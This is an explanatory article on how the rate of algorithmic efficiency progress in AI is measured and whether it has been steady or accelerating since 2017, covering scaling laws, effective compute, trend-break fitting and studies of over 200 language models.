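# Has algorithmic progress in AI been steady or accelerating since 2017?

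## What algorithmic progress is and how its rate is measured

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in training methods, model designs and the use of data that lets developers train a model to the same performance with less computing power, or to better performance with the same amount. The best-known example is the Transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that nearly all large language models now use. Researchers' estimates of the yearly saving in computing power differ widely, and they disagree about whether the rate has changed since 2017.

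Forecasts of AI depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own improvement without added hardware. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

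### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of training text takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

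Developers train a model in two phases. In pre-training, the long and expensive first phase, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Post-training is everything that follows, such as fine-tuning on worked examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. In post-training, developers also train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out long chains of working before they answer. Writing these chains takes inference compute, the compute a finished model uses when it answers, which is separate from training compute.

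The usual measure of pre-training performance is loss, the model's average error in predicting text, where lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a guess among seven equally likely tokens.

Loss falls in a regular way as training runs grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed that it follows a power law in model size, in amount of data and in compute, so long as the other ingredients are not in short supply. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law, and the simplest version is

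$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is compute, $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, $a$ is a constant and $\alpha$ sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. The exponent is small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, obtained 0.093 for small Transformers, and at that value ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the loss above the floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that such a law is a local empirical fit, since different training set-ups can have different slopes.

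### Efficiency, effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by holding performance fixed and tracking how much compute is needed to reach it. Compute has the same unit on every task. Gains in performance are harder to compare, which is the reason Hernandez and Brown (2020) gave for this approach in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. For example, a rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five percentage points.

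Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, relative to a reference method. Suppose a 2020 method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss and a 2022 method needs 2.5 × 10²¹. The newer method is four times as efficient, so efficiency has doubled twice in two years and its doubling time is 12 months.

A doubling time of $T$ months means a yearly factor of $2^{12/T}$. Twelve months gives a factor of 2 a year, eight months gives about 2.8 and six months gives 4. Small differences compound, so after five years a twelve-month doubling time gives a factor of 32, while an eight-month doubling time gives about 180. Converting rates to a common scale makes papers easier to compare. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates: a halving of compute every 8 months, a factor of 4 a year and a factor of 3 a year. As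 doubling times, these are 8, 6 and about 7½ months.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer runs the 2022 method above with 10²³ FLOP, the effective compute is 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 terms. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying a 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, because the 25 came from a single image-recognition task and the 300,000 from the largest runs in any field.

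Compute-equivalent gain measures the same saving by how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare additions that developers make after the initial training, such as access to a web browser. If a model with the addition has training compute $C$, and a model without it would need an estimated $C'$ to perform as well, the gain is $C'/C$. For example, if a model trained with 10²³ FLOP solves 60% of a set of problems using a calculator, and a model without a calculator needs 5 × 10²³ FLOP to do the same, the gain is 5. A gain applies only to the tasks on which it was measured. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 on instruction-following and none on many other language tests.

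*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes a problem with these definitions. The factor by which 2020 methods would need more compute to match 2024 results may differ from the factor by which 2024 methods reduce the compute needed to match 2020 results. The two factors are equal if a new method reduces compute by the same factor at every size of training run. Gundlach and colleagues do not assume this, and write the gain as a function of compute, $f(C)$. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain grows with compute.

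### Three ways of measuring the rate

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train old and new methods to the same target and count the operations each needs. Hernandez and Brown did this with image classifiers. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. The lowest compute needed to reach it fell 44-fold by 2019. The network that set the 2019 record needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half the operations per pass.

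Retraining gives control over the comparison, but the result still depends on how the networks are trained and which accuracy target is used. AlexNet was close to its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its makers had stopped there, the measured 44-fold efficiency gain would have been 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) smoothly instead of in steps often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks two to four times. Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same doubling time at a second, higher accuracy, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites later work on image recognition in which the figure varied by a factor of ten depending on the accuracy threshold.

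The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, is a language-model counterpart. Competitors race to train a small model with about 124 million active parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed body of text, using eight processors of a fixed type. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the contest's records as a time series, since each record includes the design, training curve and training time. Some of the winning tricks probably do not carry over to large models, as the contest's founder has acknowledged.

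Nobody retrains a decade of large models at full size, so a second approach works from published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 with test results on standard texts, and fitted a scaling law with a time term:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

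Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $Y$ the publication date and $Y_0$ a reference date. $E$ is the floor. The two fractions are the errors that come from a finite model and finite data, and the exponentials shrink those errors as the years pass even if $N$ and $D$ stay put. A model from a later year thus performs as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. The fit gives a doubling time for each, $T_N = (\alpha/a)\ln 2$ and $T_D = (\beta/b)\ln 2$, and because compute is proportional to $N \times D$ the two growth rates add:

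$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

This approach covers many models and a long period. But its formula assumes a constant rate of progress, so it gives one average for the whole period unless researchers add a term that lets the rate change. It also assumes that all models of the same date are equally efficient, which they are not. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a related regression to the benchmark scores of 809 models, with separate terms for release period and developer. Even among models from the same developer, after adjustment for release period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

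The third approach compares the training compute of models that reach the same capability score. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are poor material for this, because models go from near 0% to near 100% on them within a few years or even months. A capability index gets round the problem by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and chose the values that best reproduce the known scores through an S-shaped curve:

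$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so two models' capability scores can be compared even if the models share no benchmark, just as two chess players' ratings can be compared even if they have never played each other.

The main index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its scale puts the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Benchmarks differ in slope, which is how sharply expected scores rise with ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, about 145. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the benchmark with the shallow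 slope and from 25% to 72% on the steep one. The calculation doesn't use release dates or compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves. It relies on the assumption that one number can represent ability, though Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on one that involves images.

There are two ways to estimate efficiency gains from capability scores. The first is to pick a capability level and plot, over time, the least compute any model has needed to reach it. These trends often rest on a handful of models, which can give odd results. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.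 The second way is to estimate how much capability extra compute adds within a family of models that share one training recipe, subtract that from the progress of leading models, and convert the remainder back into compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues had enough data to do this for three families, all from Meta.

### What each measure includes

| | Retraining to a fixed target | Scaling law fitted to text loss | Compute at equal capability score |
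|---|---|---|---|
| Better training data | Left out when the data is fixed | Included, mixed with better algorithms | Included, mixed with better algorithms |
| Post-training | Left out | Left out | Gains partly included, compute mostly unknown |
| Inference compute | Left out | Left out | Can raise the score at no recorded cost |

Data is the hardest of these to classify. If a developer filters web text more carefully and then needs half as much of it, the measured efficiency doubles, even though the filter may not count as an algorithm. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, complicates the measurement further. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of its teacher model, BERT, with about 3% of BERT's training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models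 for this reason, but doing so requires knowing which models are distilled.

Post-training is now a large part of model development, but developers publish little about how much compute it uses. A model's capability score reflects at least some of the benefit of post-training, while its recorded compute may cover only pre-training, which would make efficiency look higher than it is. Total training compute is also often unknown for proprietary models, which are then left out of the comparison. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* acknowledges this weakness in its discussion.

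Inference compute can distort the comparison even more. In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, a second model rated 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem and submitted the best. This improved results as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold. It added only about 0.05% to training compute, but each answer took 200 times as much inference compute. On a chart of training compute alone, the improvement would appear to need almost no extra compute.

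Counting operations also misses savings from lower-precision arithmetic and from software that keeps processors busier. In the NanoGPT speedrun, these savings amounted to a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026, though the code was already highly optimised at the start.

### Three views of the rate

Researchers disagree about what such measurements show. Some conclude that the rate has been steady, with efficiency doubling at about the same interval since 2017, and that the data give no good reason to think otherwise. Others conclude that it has risen, citing newer, higher efficiency estimates and capability scores that began climbing faster in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Gundlach and colleagues argue that there is no single rate. They attribute most of the measured gain to a few improvements whose benefits depend on scale. The estimated rate therefore depends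 on how much compute developers were using and on which older method serves as the reference, and growth in compute can be mistaken for a stream of new ideas.

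## What steady progress, a single jump and acceleration would look like in the data

Whether progress has been steady is a question about the shape of a curve. Let $E(t)$ be algorithmic efficiency after $t$ years. On a logarithmic scale to base 2, one unit is one doubling, and the slope of the curve is the rate of progress in doublings a year. Steady progress is a straight line:

$$\log_2 E(t) = a + bt$$

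Here $a$ is the starting level and $b$ the rate.

Steady progress can look like acceleration on a linear scale. At 1.5 doublings a year, efficiency rises from 1 to 2.8 in the first year and from 181 to 512 in the sixth. The absolute gain is about 180 times larger in the sixth year, even though efficiency multiplies by 2.8 in both. If progress is measured as compute saved on a fixed task, the absolute gains shrink instead, from 65% of the original requirement in the first year to 0.4% in the sixth.

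Growth accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before, as happened with world population. The population took 1,100 years to double from about 200 to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, according to *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* by the research organisation Forethought.

### Formulas for the candidate curves

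| History | $\log_2 E(t)$ | Rate, in doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | $a + bt$ | $b$ throughout |
| One-off jump at $t_0$ | $a + bt$ before, $a + bt + J$ after | $b$ on both sides of the jump |
| Trend break at $t_0$ | $a + bt$ before, $a + bt + d(t-t_0)$ after | $b$ before, $b + d$ after |
| Smooth acceleration | $a + bt + ct^2$ | $b + 2ct$ |
| Hyperbolic growth | $a - m\log_2(1 - t/t^*)$ | $m/[(t^*-t)\ln 2]$ |

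A jump multiplies efficiency by $2^J$ at one moment and leaves the slope unchanged. But it raises the average growth rate over any window of $L$ years that contains it from $b$ to $b + J/L$ doublings a year. If efficiency otherwise doubles once a year, an eightfold jump ($J = 3$) raises the average to 2 doublings a year over three years, 1.5 over six and 1.25 over twelve.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) plotted the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. It rose steadily, with small fluctuations and one conspicuous jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added neural networks. The Transformer is the obvious candidate for such a jump in language models. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress in general as long periods of refinement separated by rare changes of architecture.

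In a trend break, the slope changes without a jump in the level. Researchers often look for breaks in capability scores, which they use in place of $\log_2 E$. This is reasonable because Ho, Denain and colleagues treat capability as linear in the logarithm of training compute among models with the same training recipe, so scores follow a straight line if effective compute grows by the same factor each year. But scores also rise when developers use more compute, so a bend in them doesn't necessarily come from $E$.

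In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, with the break in April 2024. Epoch AI compared this fit only with a single straight line and left smooth acceleration for later work, so the result supports a change in slope but doesn't show that the change was sudden.

A jump and a change of slope can also happen together. In a fit to data from September 2026, Epoch AI drew one line through the leading non-reasoning models and another through the leading reasoning models, with slopes of 6 and 14 points a year. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the second line was 4.7 points above the first, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. A continuous trend-break model has no term for a jump, so the jump moves the estimated break or steepens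 the later slope instead. This may partly explain why the break in the continuous fit falls five months before the first reasoning models.

Under smooth acceleration there is no special date. The rate rises by $2c$ every year. Hyperbolic growth is more extreme, and comes from a feedback equation:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = kE^{p}$$

If $p = 1$, growth is proportional to the current level and progress is steady. If $p > 1$, each doubling takes $2^{-(p-1)}$ times as long as the previous one. At $p = 2$, for example, every doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and the curve has a vertical asymptote at $t^*$. In the table, $m$ is $1/(p-1)$.

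*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) works through an illustration, not a forecast, with $p = 1.39$ and an initial rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. The first doubling takes 3.9 months, each later one takes 24% less time than the last, and the asymptote comes after about 17 months. The first doubling alone would be weak evidence of acceleration, since it arrives only about two weeks earlier than it would under steady growth.

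In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) takes the asymptote, where efficiency would become infinite, as a sign that the model must stop applying before that point. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. For example, the equation $dE/dt = E\log E$ gives a double exponential, in which the logarithm of efficiency grows exponentially.

The same curve can have quite different causes. Erdil and colleagues use a law from the economics of growth, in which research input $I$ drives progress and ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises:

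$$\frac{1}{E}\frac{dE}{dt} = \theta E^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

With $\beta > 0$, a steady rate requires ever more research, so a straight line does not show that research effort was constant. For example, if $\lambda/\beta$ is 1.5 and research input doubles every year, efficiency settles at 1.5 doublings a year. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, research input grows in proportion to $E$. Ord shows that the law then becomes the feedback equation with $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$, so the rate rises if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

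### Three histories with the same total

Three invented histories run from the start of 2017 to the start of 2023. In history A, efficiency doubles 1.5 times every year. In history B, the rate rises linearly from 1 doubling a year to 2. History C has 1 doubling a year plus one eightfold jump in the middle of 2019. After $t$ years, efficiency has doubled $1.5t$ times in A and $t + t^2/12$ times in B. In C, it has doubled $t$ times before the jump and $t + 3$ times after it.

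Each cell gives the doublings since the start of 2017, with the efficiency factor in brackets.

| Start of year | A: steady | B: rising rate | C: one jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| 2018 | 1.50 (2.8) | 1.08 (2.1) | 1 (2) |
| 2019 | 3.00 (8) | 2.33 (5.0) | 2 (4) |
| 2020 | 4.50 (23) | 3.75 (13) | 6 (64) |
| 2021 | 6.00 (64) | 5.33 (40) | 7 (128) |
| 2022 | 7.50 (181) | 7.08 (136) | 8 (256) |
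| 2023 | 9.00 (512) | 9.00 (512) | 9 (512) |

A, B and C all reach 9 doublings, a factor of 512, with an average doubling time of eight months. At the start of 2023, however, efficiency is doubling every eight months in A, every six in B and every twelve in C, so a forecaster who extended the average would be right only about A.

A and B are hard to tell apart even though B's rate doubles. They differ most at the start of 2020, by 0.75 doublings, a factor of about 1.7. A researcher who didn't know the true curve would see an even smaller difference, because a fitted line passes between the points. The best straight line through B's seven values in the table has a slope of exactly 1.5 and is within a factor of about 1.3 of each value. Real models of the same date differ by far more than this. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread within single developers.

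### Which observations tell the histories apart

If researchers retrained a 2017 method and a 2023 method to the same target, they would measure a factor of 512 in all three histories, and therefore the same average rate. To tell the histories apart, they would also have to retrain methods from the years in between.

The most useful methods for detecting a jump are those from just before and just after it. In the middle of 2019, history C goes from 2.5 doublings to 5.5, while A is at 3.75 and B is at about 3.0. Just after the jump, C is ahead of B by a factor of more than 5. No single date is as informative for a gradual change like B's, so researchers need good measurements near the middle as well as at both ends.

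Researchers can also test single innovations by training models with and without them. An innovation with a compute-equivalent gain of 8 could be the jump in C. If every innovation tested is equivalent to 10% or 20% more compute, a jump is unlikely, unless several arrived together or the tests missed a larger one. These experiments cannot distinguish A from B, because both could consist of equally small improvements that arrive at different rates.

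The threshold for calling an improvement a jump depends partly on scale. Li and colleagues model progress as a staircase, in which separate ideas arrive at random times and each multiplies efficiency by some factor. Progress is steady in the long run if the average arrival rate is constant, and accelerates if the rate grows with capability. If each idea adds 10%, history A needs about 11 ideas a year and looks like a smooth line. If each idea multiplies efficiency by ten, the same average progress needs fewer than three ideas in six years, and a plot would show two or three jumps with flat stretches between them.

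Slow adoption can also spread a jump over several years. If the eightfold improvement in history C spread evenly through the field over two years, the data would show 2.5 doublings in each of those years and then one a year again. A researcher whose data ended during those two years would see a trend break. Only later data could show whether the higher rate lasted.

Data from later years also helps distinguish the other histories. If all three continue in the same way to the start of 2025, A reaches 12 doublings, B 13.3 and C 11. B is then ahead of A by a factor of 2.5, compared with at most 1.7 inside the original window, and ahead of C by a factor of 5. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests curves on later data that was not used to fit them. It fits each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measures its error on models released in the next six months,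 then adds one more model to the fitting data and repeats the process.

Epoch AI compared eight curves, including a straight line, a quadratic, a trend break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a hyperbola. This hyperbola, $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$, was steeper than the one in the table above because it applied to the index itself, which already behaves like a logarithm. On three of the four measures of capability, curves that allow a speed-up predicted better than the straight line. But for any one measure, several of these curves did about equally well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

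Other work has also tried a quadratic and a trend break as alternative descriptions of the same data. The LessWrong post *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here* examined the length of tasks that AI models can complete, on a logarithmic scale, and found that a quadratic fitted much better than a straight line. It then fitted two straight segments to the same data, using software to choose the break.

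### How the start date can create or hide an acceleration

Average rates depend on where the count begins. For the three invented histories, the average number of doublings a year up to the start of 2023 is:

| Counting from the start of | A: steady | B: rising rate | C: one jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2018 | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.60 |
| 2019 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| 2020 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
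| 2021 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 1.00 |

The underlying rate in C never changes, but the average rises over the first three rows because the jump accounts for a larger share of the progress in a shorter window. Anyone who compares only those rows would conclude that progress is accelerating in both B and C, and slightly faster in C. Once the start date moves past the jump, the average in C drops to 1, and progress seems to have slowed down.

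Splitting the period in two leads to the same difficulty. With the cut at the start of 2019, history C has 1 doubling a year before the cut and 1.75 after. With the cut at the start of 2020, it has 2 before and 1 after. In history B, by contrast, the later part is faster by half a doubling a year wherever the cut falls. Trying several cut dates is therefore more informative than trying one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried cuts from 2016 to 2020 for language models and found a pronounced difference only at 2017.

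An acceleration can also be hard to see if the data start late. The largest gap between a quadratic curve and a straight line drawn between its end points is $cL^2/4$, where $c$ is the coefficient of the squared term and $L$ is the length of the window, so halving the window cuts the gap to a quarter. For History B, the gap is 0.75 doublings over the full six years, but only 0.19 doublings, a factor of 1.14, over the last three. Those three years alone would look like steady progress at 1.75 doublings a year.

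METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a human expert needs) that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time of this horizon depends heavily on the start date. It is 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Time horizons also reflect growth in compute, so these are not rates of algorithmic progress. Under steady growth, however, the three figures should agree apart from noise, so their decline is some evidence of a speed-up. A smooth acceleration, a trend break or a jump in 2024 could each produce this decline. The three windows also overlap, so the figures are not three separate pieces of evidence.

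The first models in a time window strongly affect the slope of its trend line. When METR changed its set of tasks, the doubling time measured from 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper.

The choice of break date matters just as much. In its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, the AI developer Anthropic divided the slope of its own capability index after a break date by the slope before it. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across three break dates, one at each of the three preceding models. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the lowest ratio comes from a break at Claude Opus 4.5, where the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. The later segment contains very few models, so the newest one largely determines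 its slope.

Letting software choose the date does not remove the problem, because it will pick whichever date makes the bend look sharpest. When Ho, Denain and colleagues ran such a search on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. As a further check, Anthropic recalculated the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then. If every new model looked like a trend break when it came out, another apparent break would mean little.

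## The case that the rate has been steady

Anson Ho and Tamay Besiroglu led the 2024 study of efficiency gains in over 200 language models. In an article by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL), Besiroglu's preferred explanation of the results was that "algorithmic progress has remained at a roughly constant rate". A constant rate appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Earlier results for image recognition had also looked regular, and the economics of research may explain why the rate would hold steady even as developers spend far more. The data end in 2023, so the claim covers roughly the first six years after 2017 but not the period of reasoning models.

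### Image recognition, 2012 to 2022

Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold saving between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Most researchers they spoke to found the gains surprisingly large and regular. The table compares the networks that held the efficiency record with a steady 16-month doubling from 2012.

| Year | Network | Measured efficiency (AlexNet = 1) | Steady 16-month doubling |
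|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 1 | 1 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 2017 | MobileNet v1 | 11 | 13 |
| 2017 | ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 13 |
| 2018 | ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 23 |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 38 |

Every network is within a factor of 1.6 of the line. That is a good fit, but six networks are too few to reveal much about the shape of a curve. Even if the rate of progress doubled over six years, the curve could stay within a factor of about 1.3 of a straight line. From ShuffleNet v1 in 2017 to EfficientNet in 2019, efficiency doubled just over once, compared with one and a half doublings on the line. If anything, these few points suggest a slight slowdown after 2017.

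Hernandez and Brown found that matching the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, took ten times less compute after four years, which means efficiency doubled every 17 months. Progress in machine translation was much faster. The Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute after three years, a doubling every six months. So the rate was regular within one task but differed between tasks.

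Older fields of computing offer some precedent for long, smooth trends. On a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems from industry and academia, commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. Hernandez and Brown attribute part of the smoothness to averaging over so many problems, and note that the head of a company selling such software designed the benchmark. They raise the possibility of an algorithmic counterpart to Moore's law, the long-running regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but leave the question open.

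Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, arrived at a faster rate by a different method. Instead of retraining networks, they fitted a formula to published results on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, building on a dataset of 124 computer vision models. In their formula, accuracy depends on an effective compute budget $C$, on a logarithmic scale, and on a similar budget for data:

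$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_Y\,(Y-2012) + \alpha_C\,\ln(\text{compute})$$

Here $Y$ is the year of publication. Each year of progress adds $\alpha_Y$ to the budget, and each doubling of compute adds $\alpha_C \ln 2$. Algorithms therefore take $\alpha_C \ln 2/\alpha_Y$ years to contribute as much as a doubling of compute. With the estimates $\alpha_C = 0.154$ and $\alpha_Y = 0.159$, this is about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamples of their data, and the average was 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

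Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for the difference from 16 months. AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, which early networks could reach with a modest increase in compute, so it makes algorithmic gains look small. And when researchers retrain an old network with modern software, it may benefit from improvements that its makers didn't have. In their model, the halving time for compute is 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 6.7 months at 80% and less than one month at 88%. Comparing an easy target in the early years with a hard one later would therefore show a speed-up even if the underlying rate hadn't changed.

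The nine-month figure isn't evidence of a constant rate, though, because the formula assumes one. The year enters as $\alpha_Y(Y-2012)$, which is a straight line whatever the data look like. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred to estimate efficiency separately for each year, but they had few models, mostly from the later years, so the yearly estimates would have been too noisy. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant.

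### The fit to 231 language models

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language. They collected over 400 models with test results on three standard texts, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. The fit required each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training text size, which were available for about 231 of them. For the main analysis they kept at most three models from any one paper, since such models tend to share methods, and this removed about 50 more.

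Ho and colleagues' scaling law, which has exponential time terms, leaves many details open. For example, the constants might differ between the three texts, and progress might work through parameters, data or both. They fitted 15 versions of the law with various strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the estimates from becoming extreme, for a total of about 90 specifications.

They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the formula to all the language models except one, predicting the loss of the missing one, and repeating this for every model. A version that merely memorises its data does badly on this test. They preferred a version with separate constants for each text but a single set of exponents and a single rate of progress. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Another version predicted very slightly better, but it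 needed two more parameters and gave each text its own rate.

Versions in which progress changes the scaling law's exponents did nearly as well, explaining 88% to 91%. The data therefore fit a steady multiplication of effective compute, but they fit other descriptions of progress almost as well.

In the central estimates, the scaling exponent for parameters is 0.068 and the yearly rate of progress is 0.004, which gives a doubling time for effective parameters of (0.068/0.004) × ln 2, or nearly 12 years. For data, the exponent is 0.040 and the yearly rate is 0.036, so effective data doubles in about nine months. Adding the two growth rates gives a doubling time for effective compute of a little under nine months. Nearly all of the measured progress therefore comes from getting more out of each token of training text.

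Neither yearly rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. But when one is high in a resample of the data, the other tends to be low, so their combined effect is estimated more precisely than either rate. The median doubling time for effective compute across resamples was 8.4 months.

Ho and colleagues later revised the numbers for the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference:

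| Version and method | Median doubling time (months) | Interval (months) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, preferred specification | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) |
| March 2024, ten best specifications pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) |
| March 2024, with an added term for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 4.0 to 17.1 (95%) |
| Published, preferred specification | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) |
| Published, all specifications pooled | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 |

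In their revised paper, Ho and colleagues kept the estimate that efficiency doubles "approximately every 8 months" but widened the interval around it from 5–14 months to about 2–22 months. They call the wider range a 90% interval in the abstract and a 95% interval in the main text. Efficiency would grow 64-fold a year at the 2-month end and about 1.5-fold at the 22-month end. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates in this range.

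Ho and colleagues also made a more direct check, without the formula, by looking at how much compute later models needed to reach about the same loss as three well-known models. The doubling times were 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months at the loss levels of Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher, respectively. These lie on both sides of eight months, but each comparison uses few models, and they didn't rely on these estimates.

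As in the work on images, all of these estimates are averages, because the formula assumes a constant rate. The interval describes uncertainty about that average, not how much the rate may have varied. The doubling time could have fallen from 14 months to five and stayed within even the narrower interval.

The estimated rate would produce a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a gain that large. Gundlach and colleagues could later attribute less than a 100-fold gain at small scale to individual innovations.

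### The test for a change of rate

To test whether the rate had changed, Ho and colleagues added a variable equal to 0 for models published before a chosen year and 1 for later ones. This let the fit have different doubling times before and after the cutoff. They ran the test with a cutoff at each year from 2016 to 2020.

Progress was faster after all five cutoffs, by a wide margin with the cutoff at 2017 but usually only marginally with the other four. Ho and colleagues concluded that the test "does not provide strong evidence of a drastic speedup". They added that a weaker change remained possible because their approach had low statistical power, meaning it could easily miss a real change.

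The five results point in the same direction, but they share most of their data. All five tests put models from 2013 in the earlier group and models from 2022 in the later one, so a few unusually inefficient early models could skew every comparison. Data from before 2017 are also sparse, which makes the estimate for the earlier period less reliable than the one for the later period.

Even if the speed-up at 2017 was real, the rate may have been constant since then. Suppose that efficiency doubled every 12 months from 2012 to 2016 and every 8 months from 2017 on. A cutoff at 2019 would then show a doubling time of about 10½ months before and 8 after, although nothing changed in 2019, because the earlier period would mix slow years with fast ones. Ho and colleagues found roughly this pattern for the later cutoffs. Their result for 2016 fits less well, because nearly all the years after that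 cutoff would be fast ones, so the difference should have been almost as large as at 2017. With so few early models, it is hard to know how much weight to give this mismatch.

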